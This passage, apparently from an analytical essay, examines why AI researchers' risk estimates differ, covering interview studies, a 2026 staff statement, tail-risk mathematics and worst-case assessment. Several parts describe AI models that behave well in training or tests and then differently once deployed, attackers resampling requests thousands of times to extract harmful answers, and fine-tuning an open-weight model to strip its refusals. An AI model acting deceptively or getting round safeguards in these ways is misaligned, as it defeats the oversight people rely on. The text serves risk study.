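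Academics face the opposite pressure. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a student's work said academics treat criticism as a sign of knowledge. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a frontier-company researcher thought academics feared for their funding. Academics have good reasons to be cautious after years of unkept promises about AI. But if they also keep quiet to protect their reputations, their public statements will understate their concern, and comparisons with company staff will exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

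The more sceptical participants suspected companies of overselling. Frontier companies answer to investors, who reward the kind of bold forecasts that academic reviewers punish. Overselling could raise both hope and fear among employees who believe their own company's forecasts, because it would inflate their expectations of what AI can do. Some participants also pointed out that people who already believe such forecasts tend to leave universities for frontier companies.

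None of these reasons quite covers a comparison made by a professor in China, who described Chinese AI companies as focused on applications and said that they "just want to use AI to make some money". If he is right, companies with strong commercial motives can have very different attitudes to an intelligence explosion, and the culture of a few Californian companies may explain more than commercial motives do. However, this is one person's description of other people's views, and it fits poorly with the 2023 survey by Grace's team, in which researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk than those who took theirs in Europe or North America.

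### How much weight the interviews can bear

Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and their methods favoured people who already took the subject seriously. They found some participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Others came through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The team tried to correct for this by contacting published critics and asking participants to recommend people who disagreed with them.

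The order of the questions may have raised the count of 20 out of 25. Interviewees compared automated research with other AI risks in the eleventh of 14 main questions, after spending most of the conversation on automated research. The 4,000 researchers who answered O'Donovan's team had no such prompting when they named their greatest worry, and few mentioned anything similar. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but the interviews can't show how often company researchers think about this risk on an ordinary day.

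Severin Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody can check how often a second reader would have agreed. The team used Claude to sort participants for the charts of their positions, including those on the path to automated research and the severity of the risk. Claude read one anonymised transcript at a time and assigned each person to a category, with an option for unclear answers. Claude's maker, Anthropic, employed some of the researchers in the study, but a larger problem is that conversation is hard to sort into categories. The paper's own counts vary as a result. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expect companies to keep research-capable models increasingly to themselves, while in the results section half of 20 do. The number of participants who reject the possibility of self-sustaining improvement is one in one passage and two in another.

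The groups are also small enough for chance to matter. Suppose six of the seven frontier-company researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If employer made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would still occur about 6% of the time. The contrast is believable because participants in both groups described it themselves, but 16 people are too few to show how large it is.

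### The July 2026 statement

On 28 July 2026, a much larger group of company employees issued a public warning. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,134 people who worked for leading AI companies called on the US government to help create a way to control the pace of AI development, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The statement's website later listed 1,171 signatories, and by 11 August Field put the number at 1,224.

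The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet.

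Many signatories lead the development of the most capable models, including Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Safety leaders signed too, among them Anca Dragan of Google and Summer Yue of Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. If the strong distance claim were true, executives and capability researchers would be the least concerned people in the field. So many of them publicly described a risk of losing control that their statement is some evidence against the claim.

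The signatures don't show what share of employees are concerned, because nobody has published how many could have signed. If 5,000 employees could have, the 1,171 signatures would represent 23% of them, and if 50,000 could have, about 2%. These totals are hypothetical, and the true one would depend on whether it included, say, all of Google's staff or only those who work on AI. Even an exact percentage would be hard to interpret, because some employees may never have seen the statement, and others may have shared the worry but distrusted the US government to act on it. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also knew that their employers supported the text, so they risked little by signing it.

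Signatories also had different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must slow down a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that AI would serve the public interest, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted people to recognise that companies may need ways to coordinate. Someone could sign for Weidinger's reasons and still think extinction extremely unlikely.

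Some very worried people might refuse to sign the statement because they find its request too weak. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and is now at a nonprofit, argued in September 2026 that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another to slow down. He thought anyone doing something very dangerous should simply do it more slowly. His comments appeared in a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The number of signatures is therefore only a minimum for how many employees see this risk. More than a thousand were willing to describe it in public, but the statement doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

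### Probabilities that staff and executives have stated

Very few company employees have put a number on the risk. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind known for studying how models work internally, said in a video that Reuters described on 29 September 2026 that the chance AI could lead to human extinction was 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Hubinger gave a similar figure for the next decade, but the report of Nanda's remarks mentions no timeframe. In another video, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, declined to give an estimate, saying it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone.

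Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected these videos from current and former employees who wanted to share their concerns with the public. An employee who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% has little reason to record one, so the videos aren't evidence of what a typical employee thinks. Hubinger, Nanda and Ceron Uribe also all do safety or closely related work. Their concern is consistent with people's work shaping their view of risk more than their employer does, but it doesn't show how product staff see the risk. Contributors said that their fears were sincere and not marketing. They also complained that companies celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution, so worried staff may have little influence even at a company that discusses risk openly.

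In 2023, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei put the risk of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes this estimate. His later figure of 25%, for things going "really, really badly", matches the top of that range. The two descriptions cover different outcomes, so the figures don't show whether he has become more worried.

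Scher and colleagues, who work at a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, also quote two other heads of AI companies. In early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2017, six years before he founded xAI, Elon Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Neither gave a probability. Both men said these things before they had their companies' products to sell, though the quotations often appear as evidence of what AI executives believe about their own products. Running an AI company clearly didn't cause their alarm, but old quotations can't show whether doing so has since reduced it.

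### Whether AI fits the certainty trough

The evidence so far doesn't show concern rising steadily with distance from the companies. Another pattern to test is MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which doubt is high among the makers of a technology, low among its committed users and high again among estranged outsiders. He based the idea on his missile research, published as *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which drew on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defence officials, including former defence secretaries.

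The left side of the curve depends on how much of the work people see. An engineer who helps to produce an accuracy figure for a missile knows which tests were unrealistic and where the team had to guess, while an officer who plans around the missile receives only the figure. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie found similar doubt among the designers of nuclear weapons, even though designing ordinary atomic and hydrogen bombs was almost routine by then. They stressed that knowing how a weapon would perform took human judgement as well as experiments and theory. MacKenzie allowed that the designers may have had their own reasons for stressing this. AI researchers who emphasise how little anyone understands about their models could have such reasons too, for example wanting more money for research.

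In *Wrong, but Useful*, Christley, Mort and colleagues (2013) found partly the same pattern among people who build and use models of infectious disease. They interviewed 24 scientists, policy-makers and other users of models, mainly about the 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among British livestock. The modellers knew their models' weaknesses well but feared that officials would ignore good advice if they described those weaknesses too frankly. One user admitted to spending little time on how uncertain a model's inputs were, assuming that scientists had already checked them. Other users wanted to know more about the uncertainty, which fits the pattern less well.

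AI departs from MacKenzie's pattern on the question of whether it will soon automate its own research. The frontier-company researchers in the interviews were closest to the work and also the most confident that this would happen, while academics had more doubts. But on whether people will be able to control the resulting systems, the developers seem much more like MacKenzie's engineers, who were uncertain about the technology they built. One frontier-company researcher compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole beyond which nobody can see. Ceron Uribe's "anybody's guess" and the warning in *Pacing the Frontier* are other examples of this uncertainty.

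Estranged outsiders are easy to find. Scher and colleagues, for example, doubt that companies are on track to control superintelligence, much as opponents of a missile programme might doubt its accuracy figures. The evidence does not yet show the trough itself, the low uncertainty that MacKenzie would expect among managers and committed users. AI executives resemble the managers of a weapons programme, yet several signed the July statement. The committed users would be the businesses that build products on AI and the investors who fund it. Neither the interviews nor the statement covered them, so there is no evidence yet that they are more confident than the researchers.

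AI also blurs the line between makers and users. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers, and objected to the certainty trough because that line is blurred in their field too. Teams in several places build different parts of a climate model, so a scientist can make one part and only use the rest. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting faults in the models they had built. Engineers at frontier companies are in a similar position when they use a model to write the code for its successor. By Lahsen's argument, working closely on a model doesn't necessarily make them the best judges of its dangers.

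People's stated certainty can also change with their audience. Christley and colleagues describe a scientific paper which reported that its model could often predict exactly which farms would become infected. One of the paper's authors also worked on a government report, completed the following year, which warned that results for individual farms were too uncertain to be of much use. If one scientist can look like a confident user in the first document and a doubtful maker in the second, an AI researcher may also appear at different points on the curve in anonymous interviews, signed statements and videos for the public.

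Even a perfect fit would not show who is most concerned, because uncertainty and concern can vary separately. A researcher who can't decide whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 9% is more uncertain than one who is sure it is 20%, but has less to fear. Some of Field and colleagues' 25 participants were both uncertain and concerned. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive progress and 20 placed automated research among the gravest risks, so at least 11 did both.

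## Worst-case and typical-case assessment

Two people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still report different levels of risk, because they summarise the facts differently. Suppose users send a chatbot a million different requests, and it always gives dangerous answers to ten of them and never to the rest. A product manager who looks at ordinary use will correctly report that one answer in 100,000 is dangerous. A safety researcher will report, also correctly, that anyone who knows one of those ten requests can get a dangerous answer every time.

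### Average, high quantile and maximum

Typical-case assessment usually relies on an average. Let x be a request, and let p(x) be the chance that the model answers it harmfully. (Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer one day and a harmful one the next.) The average failure rate is the expected value of p(x) when x comes from D, the mix of requests that people ordinarily send:

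average = E[p(x)], for x drawn from D.

A high quantile describes the most dangerous requests in that mix. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define Q(n) as the level of danger that only one request in n reaches:

P(p(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n.

If Q(1,000) is 0.2, for example, one request in a thousand has at least a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer. The maximum is the highest value of p(x) for any request that someone could type, however strange:

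maximum = max p(x), over all possible x.

For the chatbot above, the average is 0.001%, Q(1,000) is zero and the maximum is 100%. To measure the size of the harm as well as its frequency, an assessor can replace p(x) with the average damage that answers to x would cause. Worst-case assessment uses the maximum, or a quantile high enough to nearly equal it.

Average-case and worst-case measures sometimes rank models in nearly the same order. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, by average harm across all the prompts and across the worst 5%. Only one pair of models changed places between the two measures. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher overall average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.46 against 0.45) but did better on the worst prompts (3.50 against 3.78). The paper emphasises how much an average can hide, but its overall scores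 mostly show that models with worse averages also do worse on the worst prompts. Three AI models judged the answers, and one of them was the model that scored best. Harm on the worst 5% of prompts (about 45) is also far more frequent than a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

### A one-in-a-million failure

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. Each use goes well with probability 1 − p, so N uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

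P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each use of a model independently has a small probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is close to 1 − e^(−Np). If p is one in a million and people use the model a million times a day, Np is 1 and the chance of at least one failure that day is 63%. The average is one failure a day, but some days have none and others have several. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures and puts the chance at about 1, but Np is a good approximation of the chance only when Np is much smaller than 1.

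If a model fails harmfully once in every million requests, a person who makes 20 requests a day for ten years has about a 7% chance of seeing the failure. A team that tests the model 1,000 times before release has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If people use the model a billion times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times daily. Almost every user could truthfully call the model safe based on their own experience, even though the company that runs it would have to deal with harm every day.

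### Failures that happen together

The formula assumes that one failure makes another no more likely, which is doubtful for AI. Copies of a model have the same flaws, and a faulty update or a widely shared trick for getting round its safeguards can affect many of them at once. Suppose that uses fall into groups of k that always fail together. There are then N/k independent groups, so the chance of at least one failure in a day becomes

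1 − (1 − p)^(N/k),

and each failure affects k uses. The table keeps p at one in a million and N at a million uses a day.

| Uses that fail together | Chance of a failure on a given day | Average wait between failures | Uses affected each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1 day | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 3 years | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 2,700 years | 1,000,000 |

Every row averages one failed use a day, but failures become rarer and larger further down the table. If failures come a thousand uses at a time, a company has a 69% chance of seeing none in its first year. Its staff could then truthfully report no failures, even though the product is no safer on average than one that fails most days.

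Using models from several companies should help, but those models also share flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would also mislead people. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when different companies had built them.

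Decades ago, software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the chance that most versions fail falls exponentially as versions are added, provided they fail independently. In the 1986 Knight-Leveson experiment, 27 programmers worked without contact with one another, but their programs did not fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents and also found many shared failures, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). In another study cited there, a majority vote among five AI-written versions brought less than half of the improvement that independence would have allowed. Diversity still helped, but multiplying the versions' failure rates together would have badly underestimated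 the chance that most of them would fail at once.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. The paper compares this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value. Real markets have features that could strengthen or weaken the effect, but if it holds outside the simulation, better models could make failures rarer but larger.

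### When someone looks for the failure

The average failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to what happens when an attacker chooses the request. Suppose a company finds half of the requests that produce dangerous answers and fixes the model's responses to them. The average failure rate may fall by half, but an attacker who can still find one of the other requests is hardly worse off. The relevant measure for the attacker is the highest probability of a dangerous answer among all the requests they can find with their time and skill.

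People may not need much skill to get harmful answers from a model. Angell and colleagues gave five small safety-trained models 313 undisguised harmful requests. For each request, they compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
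| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one try but not after 10,000. Part of the increase in harmful answers may come from errors by the software that judged them. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flagged answer in 10,000 tries, even if every answer was harmless. But the same software flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its errors can't explain most of the result for the two middle models unless it judged them much less accurately.

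Few ordinary users would ask the same forbidden question 10,000 times, but an attacker can write a short program to do it. A product team could therefore cite the middle column and a safety researcher could cite the last column, without disputing each other's measurements.

### Small frequent failures and vast rare ones

Expected harm, the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it does, makes failures of different sizes comparable. If one in a thousand uses of a product produces a mistake that costs $10 to fix, these mistakes cost an average of one cent per use. If one use in ten billion contributes to a disaster that costs $10 billion, the disaster costs an average of $1 per use, which is a hundred times the expected harm of the mistakes.

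A team that watched this product for a year would record about 365,000 mistakes and have a 96% chance of seeing no disaster, so it would naturally spend its time on the mistakes. That might be the right choice. Whether the mistakes or the disaster would cost more per use depends on the probability of the disaster, which the team can't observe. If the disaster happened once in ten trillion uses, it would cost a tenth of a cent per use on average, less than the mistakes, and the first year would almost certainly look the same.

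Expected harm also doesn't distinguish between recoverable and permanent losses. A company can pay for a thousand small mistakes with revenue from other sales, but nobody can make up for human extinction. Someone who gives extra weight to permanent losses will worry about a rare disaster even when its expected harm is smaller than that of many small mistakes.

### Worst-case thinking in computer security and alignment

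Computer security specialists were looking for worst cases long before AI safety became a profession. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, described their outlook in *The Security Mindset* (2008), using the example of a toy ant farm. The toy came with a card that the owner posted to the manufacturer to receive live ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address he gave it. He argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail, and that this way of thinking is hard to teach.

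Some readers objected that good engineers think about failure constantly. Pat Cahalan replied in the comments that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood weakening the ground under a building, whereas security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. He added that in practice the engineer is often the better person to listen to, because accidents can be orders of magnitude more common than attacks. Another commenter, the programmer and company founder Emmett Shear, wrote that he couldn't build a system and look for ways to exploit it on the same day. If most people have the same difficulty, giving the two tasks to different staff would be enough to produce different views of the same product.

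Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, introduced the idea to AI alignment. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* argues that the danger arises whenever a process selects strongly for particular outcomes, even without a human enemy, because such a process can push a system into states its designers never imagined. An AI system that searches for the most effective way to reach a goal could do this without any hostility.

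In 2021 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris published *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, which separates several reasons for assuming the worst that he thought researchers often confused. One reason is that an AI may be working against its overseers. If a misaligned AI is looking for a way past ten safeguards, strengthening only nine of them achieves little. Shlegeris pointed out that this reasoning doesn't apply to the training process that produces the AI, because training isn't designed to produce a harmful model. If half of the models that training might produce were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk from training therefore depends on how common harmful models are, not just on whether one is possible.

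Researchers may also assume the worst case for a reason that doesn't depend on how likely they think it is. Cryptographers, for example, assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is rarely true, but a code that withstands constant eavesdropping will also work without it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* added that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than a realistic one.

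Researchers may also focus on bad scenarios because their work would make the most difference there. Shlegeris supposed that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research advances. A small advance then reduces the chance of disaster, d, in proportion to d × (1 − d). This product is 0.25 when d is 50% and about 0.01 when d is 1%, so the same advance does roughly 25 times as much good in the more dangerous world. People who consider disaster unlikely should therefore prepare for worlds worse than they expect. According to Shlegeris, many prominent alignment researchers do this, although they put the chance of disaster well below 50%.

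Mary Phuong, who discussed the post with Shlegeris, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the worlds where they do. A developer who misses this distinction may hear a safety researcher talk only about catastrophes and conclude that the researcher expects one, just as a visitor might wrongly conclude that a fire inspector expects the building to burn down.

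### Whether a worst case has any limits

Schneier himself later attacked worst-case thinking in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010). He thought people had started asking what was possible instead of what was likely. He complained that worst-case thinking considers the drawbacks of an action but not its benefits, and that it requires anyone who proposes something to prove that the worst case is impossible. It can also support either side of almost any argument. For example, someone could oppose a nuclear power station because it might melt down, or support it because a country that doesn't build one might run out of electricity and collapse into anarchy.

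This is consistent with his earlier essay. The security mindset is a way of finding weaknesses, and he objects to people making decisions as though every weakness they can imagine will lead to disaster. A decision also requires some idea of how likely the disaster is and what people would have to give up to prevent it. His objection applies to safety researchers who move directly from "this could happen" to "nobody should build this", and equally to developers who argue that slowing down could let a hostile power take over the world, which is another worst case.

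Assessors can limit speculation about worst cases by specifying what an attacker can do. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Anyone can download and modify such a model, and its maker can't recall it afterwards. Attackers could train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so testing how often the released version refused them would have been a poor measure of the danger.

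In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with expert knowledge, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model comparable to OpenAI's gpt-oss from scratch. They trained versions of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two fields where they thought misuse could do severe harm. They then compared these versions with other companies' open-weight models and with o3, which OpenAI offers only through its own services.

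The training removed nearly all refusals. It substantially improved the model's performance in biology but did little for cybersecurity, where the model's weaknesses were mostly general ones, such as poor time management. The modified versions still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. In biology, they did slightly better than the open-weight models already available. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the existing danger, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

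The study shows that developers also use worst-case assessment, and that its results can be reassuring. But it covered only the worst case that one team could find, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data or better tools might have produced a more dangerous model. They also didn't retrain the rival models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

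The most important warning from Wallace and colleagues concerns marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. If each of ten releases is 10% more capable than the one before, every step looks small, but the last release is about 2.6 times as capable as the model that preceded all ten. They therefore advise companies to consider the absolute level of risk as well. Two people who accepted all of their measurements could still disagree about the release if one judged it by marginal risk and the other by absolute risk.

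### Defences outside the model

Even an accurate worst-case assessment of a model may be a poor guide to the harm it causes in practice. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because only the sender's plan makes the email harmful. Refusals would block many legitimate emails, and a determined fraudster could get round them. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people better, and they work whether or not an AI wrote the message.

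Suppose an attacker can always get the model to help, but three later defences each stop 90% of attacks. If the defences work independently, one attack in a thousand succeeds (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Someone who tested only the model would report a failure rate of 100%, while someone who studied the whole system would report 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, the ability of a society to limit harm and recover from it. They would rather strengthen hospitals' computer systems and screen orders for dangerous biological materials than restrict who can have powerful AI. They argue that restrictions create a single point of failure, because a society that relied on keeping a model scarce has little other protection if the model leaks or becomes cheap to copy. Restrictions also leave more people dependent on the same few models, so one flaw can affect them all, as when computer worms spread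 through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Although Narayanan and Kapoor criticize worst-case thinking, they use it effectively in this argument against restrictions.

But correlated failure is also a problem for their own approach. The figure of one in a thousand holds only if the defences fail independently, and an intelligent attacker will look for a route that avoids all three. If all three had the same blind spot, an attacker who found it would succeed every time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that when the same kind of model writes software, defends it and tests it, a weakness that one stage misses is likely to get past the others.

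Many of the defences also don't exist yet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to adopt new technology as slowly as organisations do. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk, and call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They still favour resilience over restrictions, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones and restrictions would therefore provide little extra time. But a safety researcher could agree with them that governments should build resilience and be much more worried than they are that governments won't do it.

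Resilience is also easier to recommend against familiar harms than against an AI that outwits the people defending against it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI prone to misreading its instructions would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They treat deception, where an AI behaves well only until it has enough power, as an engineering problem, and say that better AI tools will also help to detect it. Shlegeris expects a misaligned AI to wait until its makers release it before misbehaving. If so, good behaviour in minor jobs would be weak evidence that it is safe. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related criticism that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but this would not make it similar to earlier technologies. It nevertheless says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences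 more necessary.

### Putting a probability on rare failures

A maximum shows how bad things can get, but not how often they will. For some failures, researchers can supply the missing probability. Angell and colleagues do so by making a rare event common and then correcting for having done so. They alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and give each harmful one a weight equal to

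(probability that the original model writes it) ÷ (probability that the altered model writes it).

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the answers estimates how often the original model would fail. With 500 answers, the team could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling of the same size would usually have found no failures at that rate.

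Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, predict the failures that will appear when many more people use a model. They measure p(x) for between 100 and 1,000 requests and convert each value into a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)). Among the most dangerous requests, the share that exceeds a given score tends to follow a simple pattern:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

One forecasting method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to predict the score of the most dangerous request among tens of thousands. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the predictions came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

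Both methods need someone to specify the harmful behaviour in advance and collect requests that might cause it. Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests will resemble those they tested, which would not hold if an attacker adapted. The methods can estimate the probability of a worst case for a particular model, but not the probability of human extinction, because nobody can sample thousands of futures and count how many end in extinction.

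Narayanan and Kapoor, like Gold, reject numerical estimates of AI catastrophe because there are no past cases to count. They add that forecasters lack a precise model, like the rules of poker, from which to calculate the odds. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. Before those measurements, though, the astronomers had good reason to take the 2% seriously and keep watching, so the comparison doesn't show that the risk from AI is negligible.

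### How much of the gap this explains

Much of the disagreement over whether a particular model is safe arises because people are assessing different things. "Safe" can mean that the model rarely harms an ordinary user, that nobody can make it do serious harm, or that society could cope if somebody did. People who specify which they mean may find that they don't disagree.

The difference between worst-case and typical-case assessment explains much less of the gap in extinction-risk estimates. Everyone who gives such an estimate is judging the same event, and its probability already includes the worst cases, each weighted by its likelihood. If a safety researcher studies improbable disasters because of Phuong's second question, about where to concentrate, that focus is no reason to give a higher estimate. A product engineer's estimate should also include those disasters, even though they aren't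 typical.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they aim to describe the median outcome and haven't tried to attach probabilities to it. Someone could accept their entire account as the most likely future and still agree with Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk. But a developer who thinks mainly about the most likely future may put the chance of extinction near zero without having considered less likely ones. A safety researcher may put it too high if thinking often about vivid disasters makes them seem more probable.

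Worst-case thinking can also raise an estimate for good reasons. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team that labels an AI's training data and corrupts it. He doesn't consider this likely, but suspects about a hundred other scenarios are as plausible. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. A person who considered each scenario separately could dismiss them all and estimate the total risk at almost zero. But if most of the scenarios depended on the same unlikely development, such as the early arrival of superintelligence, the true figure could be far below 9.5%. Safety researchers and developers may therefore disagree about the total risk even if they agree on the probability of each scenario.

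In the 2022 forecasting tournament, existential-risk specialists and AI experts gave similar estimates when they forecast the same event, which gives some support to the idea that estimates depend on whether people assess the worst case or the typical case. But the superforecasters' median for that event was only about an eighth of the AI experts', so people can forecast the same event and still disagree about its probability.

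## How much evidence a warning needs

People who forecast the same event can also disagree because they accept different kinds of evidence. Some want to see an AI system do something dangerous before they worry. Others think a good argument about future systems is enough, because by the time anyone observes the danger, it may be too late to act.

### Engineering and philosophy

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, called these two habits Engineering and Philosophy in *More Is Different for AI*. People who take the engineering approach start from existing AI systems. They work on problems that already do harm, or small ones that seem likely to grow, and they distrust conclusions that nobody can check by experiment. People who take the philosophical approach start from systems far more capable than today's and ask how they would behave. They allow thought experiments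 about machines nobody can build yet, such as Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips because its makers told it to produce as many as possible.

Steinhardt found the same split in other subjects. On AI and the law, an engineer might ask how to regulate self-driving cars, while a philosopher might ask whether AI in the courts could undermine liberal democracy. People strongly committed to the engineering approach tended to dismiss philosophy as confused and ungrounded, while those strongly committed to the philosophical approach tended to think most engineering work had little to do with long-term safety. Steinhardt put the typical machine-learning researcher's sympathy for philosophy at about 0%.

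He had started out mostly on the engineering side, but came to think that the history of AI was a reason to take philosophy more seriously. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a later post in his series, describes how larger quantities of data or computing power have repeatedly produced new kinds of behaviour. Researchers had discussed machine learning since the 1950s, but it became the dominant approach to AI only in the 1980s and 1990s. Language models became good at picking up a new task from a few examples only once they were very large, and experiments on small models alone would have given little sign of this. If abilities can appear this way, good behaviour in today's models is weaker evidence of how their successors will behave than an engineer might assume.

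An engineer could answer that all of these examples come from observation, and that they give us reason to expect surprises but don't show which ones to expect, or rule out pleasant ones. Steinhardt argued in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) that imagining an ideal optimiser can help narrow down the possibilities, alongside what we know about current AI and about people. He thought machine-learning researchers typically gave empirical evidence 95% of the weight in their predictions and philosophy 5%, and he recommended something closer to equal weights.

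One of his own thought experiments has held up well. He imagined a model that behaves as its designers want because it has worked out that it is in training, then acts differently once people start using it. Researchers now measure how often models recognise tests, and sometimes find that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. But people remember successful predictions more easily than failed ones. Some early thought experiments featured machines that took instructions disastrously literally, whereas language models have turned out to be fairly good at understanding what people mean.

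### Who has to prove what

When there is little evidence, a decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. If critics must show that a model is dangerous, the company can release it when nobody knows either way, but if the company must show that the model is safe, it has to wait. Medicines regulators put the burden on the companies that make new drugs, while for most software it falls on critics.

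Both sides can call their own rule cautious. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use it, and a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in heavy lorries. A forecaster who predicts modest effects from AI is cautious in the accountant's sense. Someone deciding what safeguards to build may need the engineer's caution, even if they agree with the forecast.

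The right amount of evidence depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a model is unsafe, C the cost of delaying a safe model (a false alarm) and L the cost of releasing an unsafe one (a missed danger). Delay has the lower expected cost when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C ÷ (C + L).

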